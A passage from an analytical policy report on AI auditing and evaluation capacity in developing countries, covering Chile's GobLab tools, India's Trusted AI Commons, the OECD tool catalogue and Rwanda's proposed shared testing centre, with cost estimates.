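GobLab began by testing tools made by others. fAIr LAC, the Inter-American Development Bank's responsible AI initiative, describes a pilot with Chile's public purchasing agency that tested tools from fAIr LAC and the World Economic Forum. GobLab UAI (2021) also lists projects with the public health insurer and the public defender's office, in which GobLab planned an ethical evaluation of each system before the pilot.

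It then released three tools of its own. Hermosilla (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*, a presentation by GobLab's director, describes all three as open-source and in Spanish:

- an impact assessment, for identifying risks before they occur;
- a tool for measuring bias and statistical fairness;
- a transparency sheet, which turns the answers to 44 questions into a PDF explaining how a system works.

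*Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*, the Ministerio de Hacienda's announcement of the second and third tools, invited agencies to join pilots with support from the university. Chile's national research agency funded the project, which continued work GobLab began in 2020 with BID Lab, the development bank's innovation arm.

The social security institute, IPS, worked with GobLab to check for bias in a model that predicts which people will fail to collect their benefits. About 1% of IPS's monthly payments go uncollected and may expire, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Gobierno publica circular que fomenta uso responsable de herramientas de inteligencia artificial* (2023). The civil service agency tried the transparency sheet on a model used in competitions for senior posts. The social security regulator, SUSESO, said it would measure bias in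 its handling of medical leave claims. World Privacy Forum (2024) describes how SUSESO staff weigh ethical criteria against cost when they buy technology.

These accounts are good evidence that public bodies used the tools, but none describes an agency that retrained, corrected or withdrew a model because of what GobLab found. The bias check at IPS may have found nothing wrong, but the announcement does not give the result.

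GobLab's clearest effect was on policy. According to Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms*, it helped Chile's transparency council (Consejo para la Transparencia) draft guidance on what agencies should publish about their algorithms, and piloted the draft on seven algorithms in four organisations. Indice Latam quotes Hermosilla as calling the result a regulation, published in 2023, but the council's *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026) describes the text the council adopted in 2024 as recommendations.

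Compliance has been patchy. In 2026 the council asked a group of public bodies about their automated systems, including whether anyone had audited them. Ten had such systems, and five, including IPS and SUSESO, gave incomplete answers, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). Both agencies had worked with GobLab, so taking part in a pilot evidently does not ensure that an agency will be routinely open about its systems.

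In Chile, GobLab already had researchers who could build a national risk model in 2018, before the free software was available. An agency in another Spanish-speaking country can copy the software, but it would need someone to do GobLab's work in the pilots.

### Money, skills and access

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the shortage of audits is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". If someone with power over AI projects required audits and paid for them, people would learn to do the work. Eticas's own projects in these regions all took place because a development bank, development agency or UN programme chose to pay. There are precedents in other fields. American securities law in the 1930s created the modern financial audit industry, and clinical trial registrations tripled within two years of medical journals making registration a condition of publication in 2005.

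The opposing view is that skills have to come first. Orembo welcomes Kenya's membership of the international network and its regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications, but argues that both need technical capacity to be useful. A ministry without it would struggle to write the terms of an audit or judge the result. Galdon Clavell and Magaard partly agree. Elsewhere in the survey, they call state capacity "the binding constraint", meaning an institution's ability to act on a system's output or an audit's findings, such as by getting a landslide warning to a village.

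Their survey contains enough cases to compare the two explanations. In one, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in Telangana that matches people's records across government databases. In another, two civil society organisations challenged Buenos Aires's facial recognition system in court.

| System | Who asked for the work | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Laura | Development bank | Records and staff | Full report published |
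| Child-welfare score | Funder and ministry | Confidential data | Report withheld |
| Salta | No sponsor named | Published method only | Critique published |
| Samagra Vedika | Amnesty International | Refused | Method and human rights findings published |
| Buenos Aires facial recognition | Court | Court order | System declared unconstitutional |

All five audits had competent evaluators. The Buenos Aires examination had the greatest effect, and it depended on a court's power to compel access. It found that the system had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, although the law allowed searches only for people on it. Amnesty had money and skills but could not get access. The child-welfare audit had all three, but the public learned nothing from it for six years. Funding alone would not have given Amnesty access or informed the public sooner.

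The comparison is biased against the skills-first view because the table leaves out places where nobody has the skills to start an audit. The survey found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, but it cannot show whether the region lacked money, auditors or both.

If two people needed about three months to audit each of Latin America's 234 documented algorithms, the whole job would take about 117 person-years, or 39 auditors working for three years. Brazil alone has about 11,100 AI researchers by Stanford HAI's count, so the region could probably find 39 auditors if someone paid them. A small country with a handful of AI specialists might not find enough auditors of its own. Funding would then probably go to foreign auditors, as it did when development agencies hired Eticas, a Spanish firm. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's thesis is therefore more convincing for Latin America than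 for the countries with the fewest researchers.

They want funders to act first because a few institutions finance many of the systems. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year spent specifically on AI in development, and none of them makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They propose that every grant or loan for an AI system require an evaluation proportionate to the system's power over people, fund it from the project budget, and guarantee before the results are known that they will be published. They also want evaluators to study the effects on people as well as the model's performance, and funders to invest in test materials that do not depend on one company's product.

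One candidate for an audit is the $200 million partnership that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. It includes grants, model credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that many public services will come to depend on one company's model, and that the same company will supply the benchmarks used to judge them. An independent evaluation would at least give governments a second opinion on those services.

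Audit requirements from funders have drawbacks. A donor that pays for an audit may also choose the auditor and the questions, which would leave the control gap in place under a different organisation. A badly designed requirement may achieve little. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring software, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered by the law published one, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. Donors also have no direct power over systems that governments buy with their own money.

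When a government buys an AI system, the purchase contract can require the supplier to hand over predictions and outcomes for each group of people, allow an outside audit and let the government publish the findings. Chile's 2018 tender for the Child Alert System, which had a budget of about 231,000 dollars, asked bidders to identify the ethical issues themselves. According to Derechos Digitales, ethics was not among the criteria for judging the proposals, and only one bidder applied.

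## India's shared tool repository and Rwanda's offer of a shared testing centre

Countries that cannot each afford evaluators and auditors can run their own tests with software and test data from a shared repository, or have one team run tests for several countries. In February 2026 India announced a shared repository of tools, and in September Rwanda offered to host a shared testing centre for Africa.

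### What governments agreed to in New Delhi

India's shared tool repository is called the Trusted AI Commons. In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of global AI summits, the participants "recognize the development of the voluntary and non-binding Trusted AI Commons" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They describe it as a platform for tools, benchmarks and best practices that everyone can use and adapt. Governments that signed do not have to contribute tools, staff or money, and India has no deadline for opening the platform.

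The ministry lists 90 countries, 12 of them African, as endorsing the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries on 21 February, so a few governments probably signed after that.

The project was first called the "AI Safety Commons", which the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI met to discuss at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in December 2025. The programme of CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) proposed that it contain datasets and benchmarks, tools and frameworks, best practices, and governance protocols. The programme also listed a keynote by Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, and a panellist from the UK's AI Security Institute.

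By February the word "safety" had been dropped from the Commons' name. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), points out that the summit declaration left it out too. The declaration of the first summit, in 2023, used "AI safety" 15 times. The planned content of the Commons hardly changed, so the new name probably matters more to diplomats than to evaluators.

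A separate framework document sets out how the Commons should work. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy research centre, the Commons will be a "federated" repository, which usually means that contributors keep their own collections and a shared catalogue connects them. It is meant to hold evaluation tools, benchmarks, red-teaming frameworks, audit instruments and methods for reducing bias. India hosts a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers supply the content.

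By the end of the summit, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the UK. The United States signed the declaration but did not endorse the framework. Nigeria endorsed the framework but is missing from the ministry's list of countries that endorsed the declaration.

It is much less clear who will pay. India presumably covers the secretariat it hosts, but the declaration names no funder for the tools or their upkeep. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said India would propose a common funding facility, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India to Shape AI Summit Around Shared Resources, Safety*. The declaration does not mention one. In his summit speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund for AI capacity in developing countries,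 according to OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026).

### The call for tools and the antivirus comparison

On 17 February six partners invited developers anywhere to submit open-source tools for assessing AI systems. The partners were the OECD, the summit, the UK institute, Mistral AI, Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser) and ROOST (an organisation that gives away online safety software). Developers had until 31 March. The partners promised to feature selected tools in the OECD's online catalogue and to use the submissions in shaping the Commons.

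The OECD argues for such tools by comparing them with open-source antivirus software. In the early days of personal computing, it says, that software provided a practical tool for a hard technical problem and gave non-experts the confidence to use computers for work and money. Open testing tools could do the same for people who have to rely on AI.

The history is doubtful, because most early antivirus programs for personal computers were commercial products with closed code. The comparison also leaves out what makes AI testing hard. An antivirus program checks files against a list of known malicious code. The same list works everywhere, because a file that is malicious in London is also malicious in Lagos, and users don't need to understand the list.

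Whether an AI answer is harmful depends much more on language and place. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at another summit session, recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that takes the phrase literally could miss the start of labour. A test set written in English would not contain the phrase, so a speaker of the language has to add it.

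The OECD's comparison with antivirus software also applies to maintenance, though the OECD may not have intended this. An antivirus program soon misses new viruses if nobody updates it, and companies pay staff to write the updates. AI tests also go out of date, but the call for tools included no offer to pay the people who maintain them.

### What the Commons holds so far

No working public repository appears to have opened by early December 2026. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the government's list of summit results, includes two documents, the framework and a guidance note on AI governance. There is therefore no count of tools, list of contributing countries or record of anyone using the Commons. The organisers also do not seem to have published how many tools they received by the March deadline.

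Ten months is a short time for an intergovernmental project with a small secretariat, and the steering group, which meets twice a year, has had time for only one or two meetings. But India's record with similar projects is a reason for caution. *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* (Basu, 2026) describes two earlier ones. During its G20 presidency, India launched a repository of digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, to which countries can add their own examples. At the United Nations, it has promoted a portal for exchanging information on cybersecurity. Basu judges the results of this "repository diplomacy" relatively modest, though still in progress.

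### The OECD's catalogue as a precedent

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is the closest thing to a working version of the Commons. Anyone can submit an entry, but nobody has added an account of using Inspect.

Of the 20 newest entries in mid-November 2026, all uploaded since 12 October, 13 were technical, such as benchmarks, datasets and testing software. The other seven were procedural, including a checklist for companies in Qatar, a dataset on duties under the EU's AI Act, and a charter and a set of principles from the same British cybersecurity body. Five of the 20 are described as open-source software or toolkits, including TrustLLM, which dates from 2024.

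Sixteen of the 20 entries give a country of origin:

| Origin | Entries |
|---|---|
| United States | 5 |
| Ireland | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 2 |
| Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Korea, Qatar, Switzerland | 1 each |
| Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia | 0 |

One month of uploads is too small a sample to show much about the catalogue as a whole. But the global call for tools had gone out only eight months earlier, and it evidently did not bring steady entries from the regions it was meant to help.

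A tool's origin is also a poor guide to its content. The Indian entry, RAIL-HH-10K, contains 10,000 pairs of harmful and safe replies, scored on eight qualities such as fairness and privacy. Its developers built it from an Anthropic dataset. A ministry would still have to determine for itself what counts as harmful in Tamil.

A ministry could use some entries straight away. One bias-auditing tool for beginners compares approval rates between groups, much as AI Fairness 360 does. But it runs in Google Colab, so a welfare office would have to send its records to Google's servers, which data protection law may forbid. An office with a technician could run the same calculation on its own computer.

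The OECD states in a disclaimer that neither it nor its member countries have vetted or endorsed the tools in its catalogue. An official can therefore learn from the catalogue that a tool exists and roughly what it is for, but not whether it works.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance runs a stricter registry. According to OpenUK, the alliance assesses every entry against a standard that covers openness, reuse and safeguards against harm, and it accepts an AI system only if the developers publish the training data. Meta's Llama Guard would not qualify because its training data are not public. The registry includes simpleAudit, a framework for testing AI safety.

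Checks of this kind would have caught a problem at the summit itself, where Sarvam AI, which the Indian government funds, presented two small language models as open-source. OpenUK read the licence and found that it prohibited commercial use without written permission, although the company planned an open-weight release a week later. A private clinic that believed the announcement could have built a service it had no right to run. OpenUK would like the Trusted AI Commons to commit more clearly to open source.

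A licence check cannot show how often a tool is wrong. For that, a catalogue entry would need to list the tool's error rates, the languages and dates of the tests, and the names of public bodies that have used it. Basu adds that a repository should publish problems and criticisms along with benefits, since a list of "best practices" can otherwise spread systems that work badly or violate rights.

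Such checks would not take much work. If a reviewer needed three days to install a tool, run it and write up the result, one person could check 50 tools in 150 working days, which is less than a year's work. Tests in additional languages would take longer because each needs its own speakers. A small ministry would probably find 50 tools whose faults are known more useful than 1,000 unchecked ones.

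### Voluntary terms and the missing money

Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, welcome the declaration's support for open source but find no concrete commitments behind it. They contrast the declaration with recent trade agreements, such as the one between India and the United States, in which governments made binding commitments to change their laws in favour of commercial digital services.

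Chandrasekhar and Ávila's deeper objection is that free resources form a commons only if the people who make and maintain them have a say in how they develop and get something back for their work. Without that, small countries could spend money on open datasets that large AI companies then use for free. They recommend public funding for maintenance, as Germany provides through its Sovereign Tech Agency, and licences that require those who reuse a dataset to contribute money or infrastructure.

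The argument applies especially well to test data. If Ethiopian clinicians publish 200 medical questions in Amharic, a company can train its next model on them. The model will then score well on those questions even if it is no better at medicine. A testing commons therefore needs rules on access, perhaps with half of each test set kept private, and someone to enforce them.

Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to the number of countries that signed. The United States and the UK, which had refused to sign the statement of the previous summit in Paris, signed in New Delhi alongside China and Russia. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that a developing country can set the terms of an international discussion. CPPR argues that an opt-in design let nearly 100 countries take part without having to agree on one binding text. Basu thinks this design suits many developing countries,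 which can use a repository without taking sides between the large powers.

But only 22 countries had endorsed the Commons framework, about a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration. Signing also required nothing of them, so even 90 signatures would be weak evidence that anyone will contribute. Voluntary projects can still succeed, as most open-source software shows, but the ones that last usually have an employer or a foundation paying the main contributors. The troubles of the small team behind Inspect's test library show what can happen without that support.

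CPPR calls shared benchmarks "a real capacity gain" for a country like Nigeria or Tanzania that wants to check whether a system it is buying is fair. But it warns that a repository will not earn public trust if nobody has to audit the systems in use. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant made a similar point at the summit when he said that companies face no penalty for being unsafe.

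### India's own capacity

India is in a better position than most developing countries to contribute to the Commons. The Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) provide for an AI Safety Institute. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, describes it as one of three new bodies, along with an AI Governance Group and a committee of technical and policy experts. India is not among the ten members of the international network of such institutes.

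The institute's own output is hard to identify, and the list of summit results contains no software from it. India has also paid for safety research through the IndiaAI Mission, which invited proposals in December 2024. The mission received more than 400, and a committee chose five, according to AI Spectrum India's *India Selects Five Nationwide Projects to Strengthen Safe and Trusted AI*. The number of proposals is good evidence that India has people who want to do this work, but not that it has tools a ministry in another country could use.

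India could also share computing power through the Commons, whose published descriptions mention only tools, benchmarks and other documents. The IndiaAI Mission has more than 38,000 GPUs, which it rents out cheaply within India. One per cent of them, running for a little over two days, could provide the 19,500 GPU hours that Stanford's HELM needed to evaluate open models. Offering that much to evaluators in poorer countries would cost India little and would provide something that free software cannot replace.

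### Rwanda's offer

At a discussion of AI governance during the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva said Rwanda's National AI Agency was ready to host shared AI testing for the region. It would help other African countries learn to evaluate advanced systems independently, according to KT Press, a Rwandan news site.

He argued that countries should not simply trust systems that companies developed for other populations and conditions. He said most states cannot assess frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) "and will not be able to for years". He called it "ceremonial" to include such states in international talks without giving them that ability.

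Whether he is right depends on what "assess" means. Testing how well a frontier model answers questions in Hausa requires paid access, a laptop, a test set and people who can read the answers. AfroBench did something similar across 64 languages for about $2,500 per model. Most states could organise such a test within a year if they made it a priority.

Testing whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid requires specialists in those fields, secure computers and often a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which only the developer can provide. Few governments have all of this, and the prime minister's "years" sounds realistic for this kind of testing. Most African ministries probably need the language test first.

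The offer came without a published budget, partner or timetable. It is unclear how many evaluators the agency employs, whether any AI company has agreed to give it access, and whether other African governments have accepted the offer. So far Rwanda has only stated its willingness, at a meeting where it was seeking a larger role for countries like itself.

A modest centre would not be very expensive. If it employed ten people at an average annual cost of $50,000 each and spent another $50,000 a year on access to models, it would cost $550,000 a year, or $55,000 for each of ten member countries. Each member would pay roughly the cost of one evaluator for shared use of ten. Secure facilities for the most dangerous tests would cost far more, but a new centre could leave those out.

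### Plans and networks elsewhere

The idea of a shared African institution is older than Rwanda's offer. In August 2025, a group of mostly African researchers, including Samuel Segun and Rachel Adams, published *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They proposed an African AI safety institute, test sets covering at least 25 African languages, and a yearly forum under the African Union. The agenda has no staff or budget, so it depends on governments to adopt it. Rwanda's centre could carry out part of it, but the prime minister's reported remarks do not connect the two.

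Researchers and civil society organisations started their own network, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the day after the leaders met. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, CeRAI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have a safety institute soon. She argued that civil society groups notice risks that laboratory tests miss because they work close to where people use AI.

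The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a classification of harms to women and other gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents;
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs;
- an evaluation of AI tools for doctors and health information systems.

This is a sensible list, and the guidance on buying AI could matter most, since contracts can secure access for evaluators. It is unclear how far the projects have got. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (July 2026), Rebecca Finlay, the head of the Partnership on AI, mentioned a forthcoming Global South report on the state of AI safety. She did not say who was writing it, so it may or may not come from the network.

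In Southeast Asia, governments have taken the lead. Malaysia promoted an ASEAN AI Safety Network while it chaired the regional bloc in 2025, but it is unclear whether the network has tested anything since. The planned ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement might create firmer duties. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, it would be the first trade pact to require shared AI testbeds, which are controlled settings for trying out systems. If the final text keeps that requirement, members will have a legal reason to pay for shared testing, which the Trusted AI Commons does not give anyone.

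Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras told the New Delhi meeting that similar networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and he asked them to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that need several countries. He chaired the working group behind the Commons, spoke on the OECD's panel about open tools and heads one of the new network's founding institutes. His many roles should make coordination in India easier, but they also suggest that few people are available to do the work. Launching so many initiatives within about a year is therefore risky, because each additional secretariat takes up some of their time.

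### Sharing tools or sharing testers

The two routes save different kinds of labour. Suppose ten countries want to test the same health chatbot, each in a different language. An engineer needs four weeks (160 hours) to write a simple testing program, or one week (40 hours) to set up a free one. Writing and checking 200 questions takes 67 hours of clinicians' time per language, as in the Kiswahili example.

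| Hours of work | Engineers | Clinicians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country works alone | 1,600 | 670 | 2,270 |
| Shared tools | 400 | 670 | 1,070 |
| One centre using the same tools | 40 | 670 | 710 |

With these invented but plausible figures, free tools save 1,200 hours, and a centre saves another 360. If each country uses a different chatbot, the centre has to set up ten tests and loses most of that extra saving. Neither reduces the clinicians' work, which makes up 63% of the total hours with free tools and 94% with a centre.

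Free tools save more money than a shared testing centre, but only for countries that have an engineer. A country without one cannot do even the 40 hours of work, so a centre may be its only way to get a test.

Local knowledge is harder to pool than engineering. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub told the New Delhi meeting that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane works on 50. A centre in Kigali would have experts in Kinyarwanda but would still have to find speakers of Wolof or Amharic. Chair also said that farming tools with a male voice might increase violence against women where gender inequality is high. A visiting engineer is unlikely to think of that risk, and a benchmark of farming questions would not reveal it. A centre would therefore need a paid partner in every country it serves.

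A centre does have an advantage in getting access to models. A repository does not provide access, so each ministry has to approach the developer alone. An AI company is more likely to answer a request from a centre that represents ten governments, and the centre could negotiate terms that protect its right to publish. The 13 companies that signed voluntary commitments in New Delhi promised to strengthen their own testing in underrepresented languages, but that promise does not give outsiders access to their models. Relying on a single agreement also carries a risk, because all ten countries would lose access at once if the company ended it.

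A shared testing centre is less suited to audits that need confidential records. An audit of a welfare system, for example, requires data about citizens that many governments would hesitate to send to another country's agency, or could not legally send. It would be safer to run the tools on the ministry's own computers, and a centre could still send an experienced auditor to do the work there.

Testers working together can also notice patterns that separate users of the same tool would miss. A UN scientific panel observed that no single company or country is likely to see enough incidents to recognise every pattern, according to KT Press. If a chatbot gives the same wrong dose in Uganda and Zambia, health ministries using the same software may each treat it as an isolated mistake, whereas a shared centre would have both results.

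A ministry that downloads a tool can choose what to test, change the questions and publish the result, although the tool's developers have already decided how it scores answers. In a shared centre, the host usually controls the machines and the order of work. In earlier joint tests, Kenya wrote tasks while Singapore ran the models, and Rwanda could take Singapore's role in a similar arrangement within Africa. Its neighbours would then depend on Rwanda instead, which may suit them better but would still leave them without their own evaluators.

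Written rules could prevent much of this. Each member could have the right to a fixed number of tests a year on subjects it chooses, and could send an evaluator to work at the centre for six months before returning home. The centre would also have to be free to publish bad results about systems the Rwandan government uses. A body inside a government agency may find that difficult, so a board drawn from several countries should decide what to publish.

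Some published proposals assume that countries need both routes. UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, recommends connecting existing open-source repositories through trusted hubs that check quality. It also recommends a global centre modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network, which helps developing countries with technical projects on request. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* proposes that safety institutes form a network with no central authority, much like the internet. Finlay points to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share equipment that none would build alone.

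CERN is a useful model mainly because its members pay every year, whether or not they are interested in its latest experiment. The World Economic Forum's *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus* notes that independent evaluation often needs long-term funding to develop, and that philanthropy could provide this funding at the start. A three-year grant for salaries would help India's repository or Rwanda's proposed testing centre more than further endorsements would.

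Rwanda and India could try combining the testing centre and the repository on a small scale. Kenya already has staff who have marked Kiswahili answers and written test tasks, and Kiswahili is also an official language in Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda. The four countries could test one health chatbot together in Kigali, with Kenyan and Tanzanian clinicians writing the questions and an engineer from each country helping to run the models. They could then publish the code, half of the questions and the automated judge's error rates through the Trusted AI Commons. By the estimates above, the test would take a few hundred hours of work.
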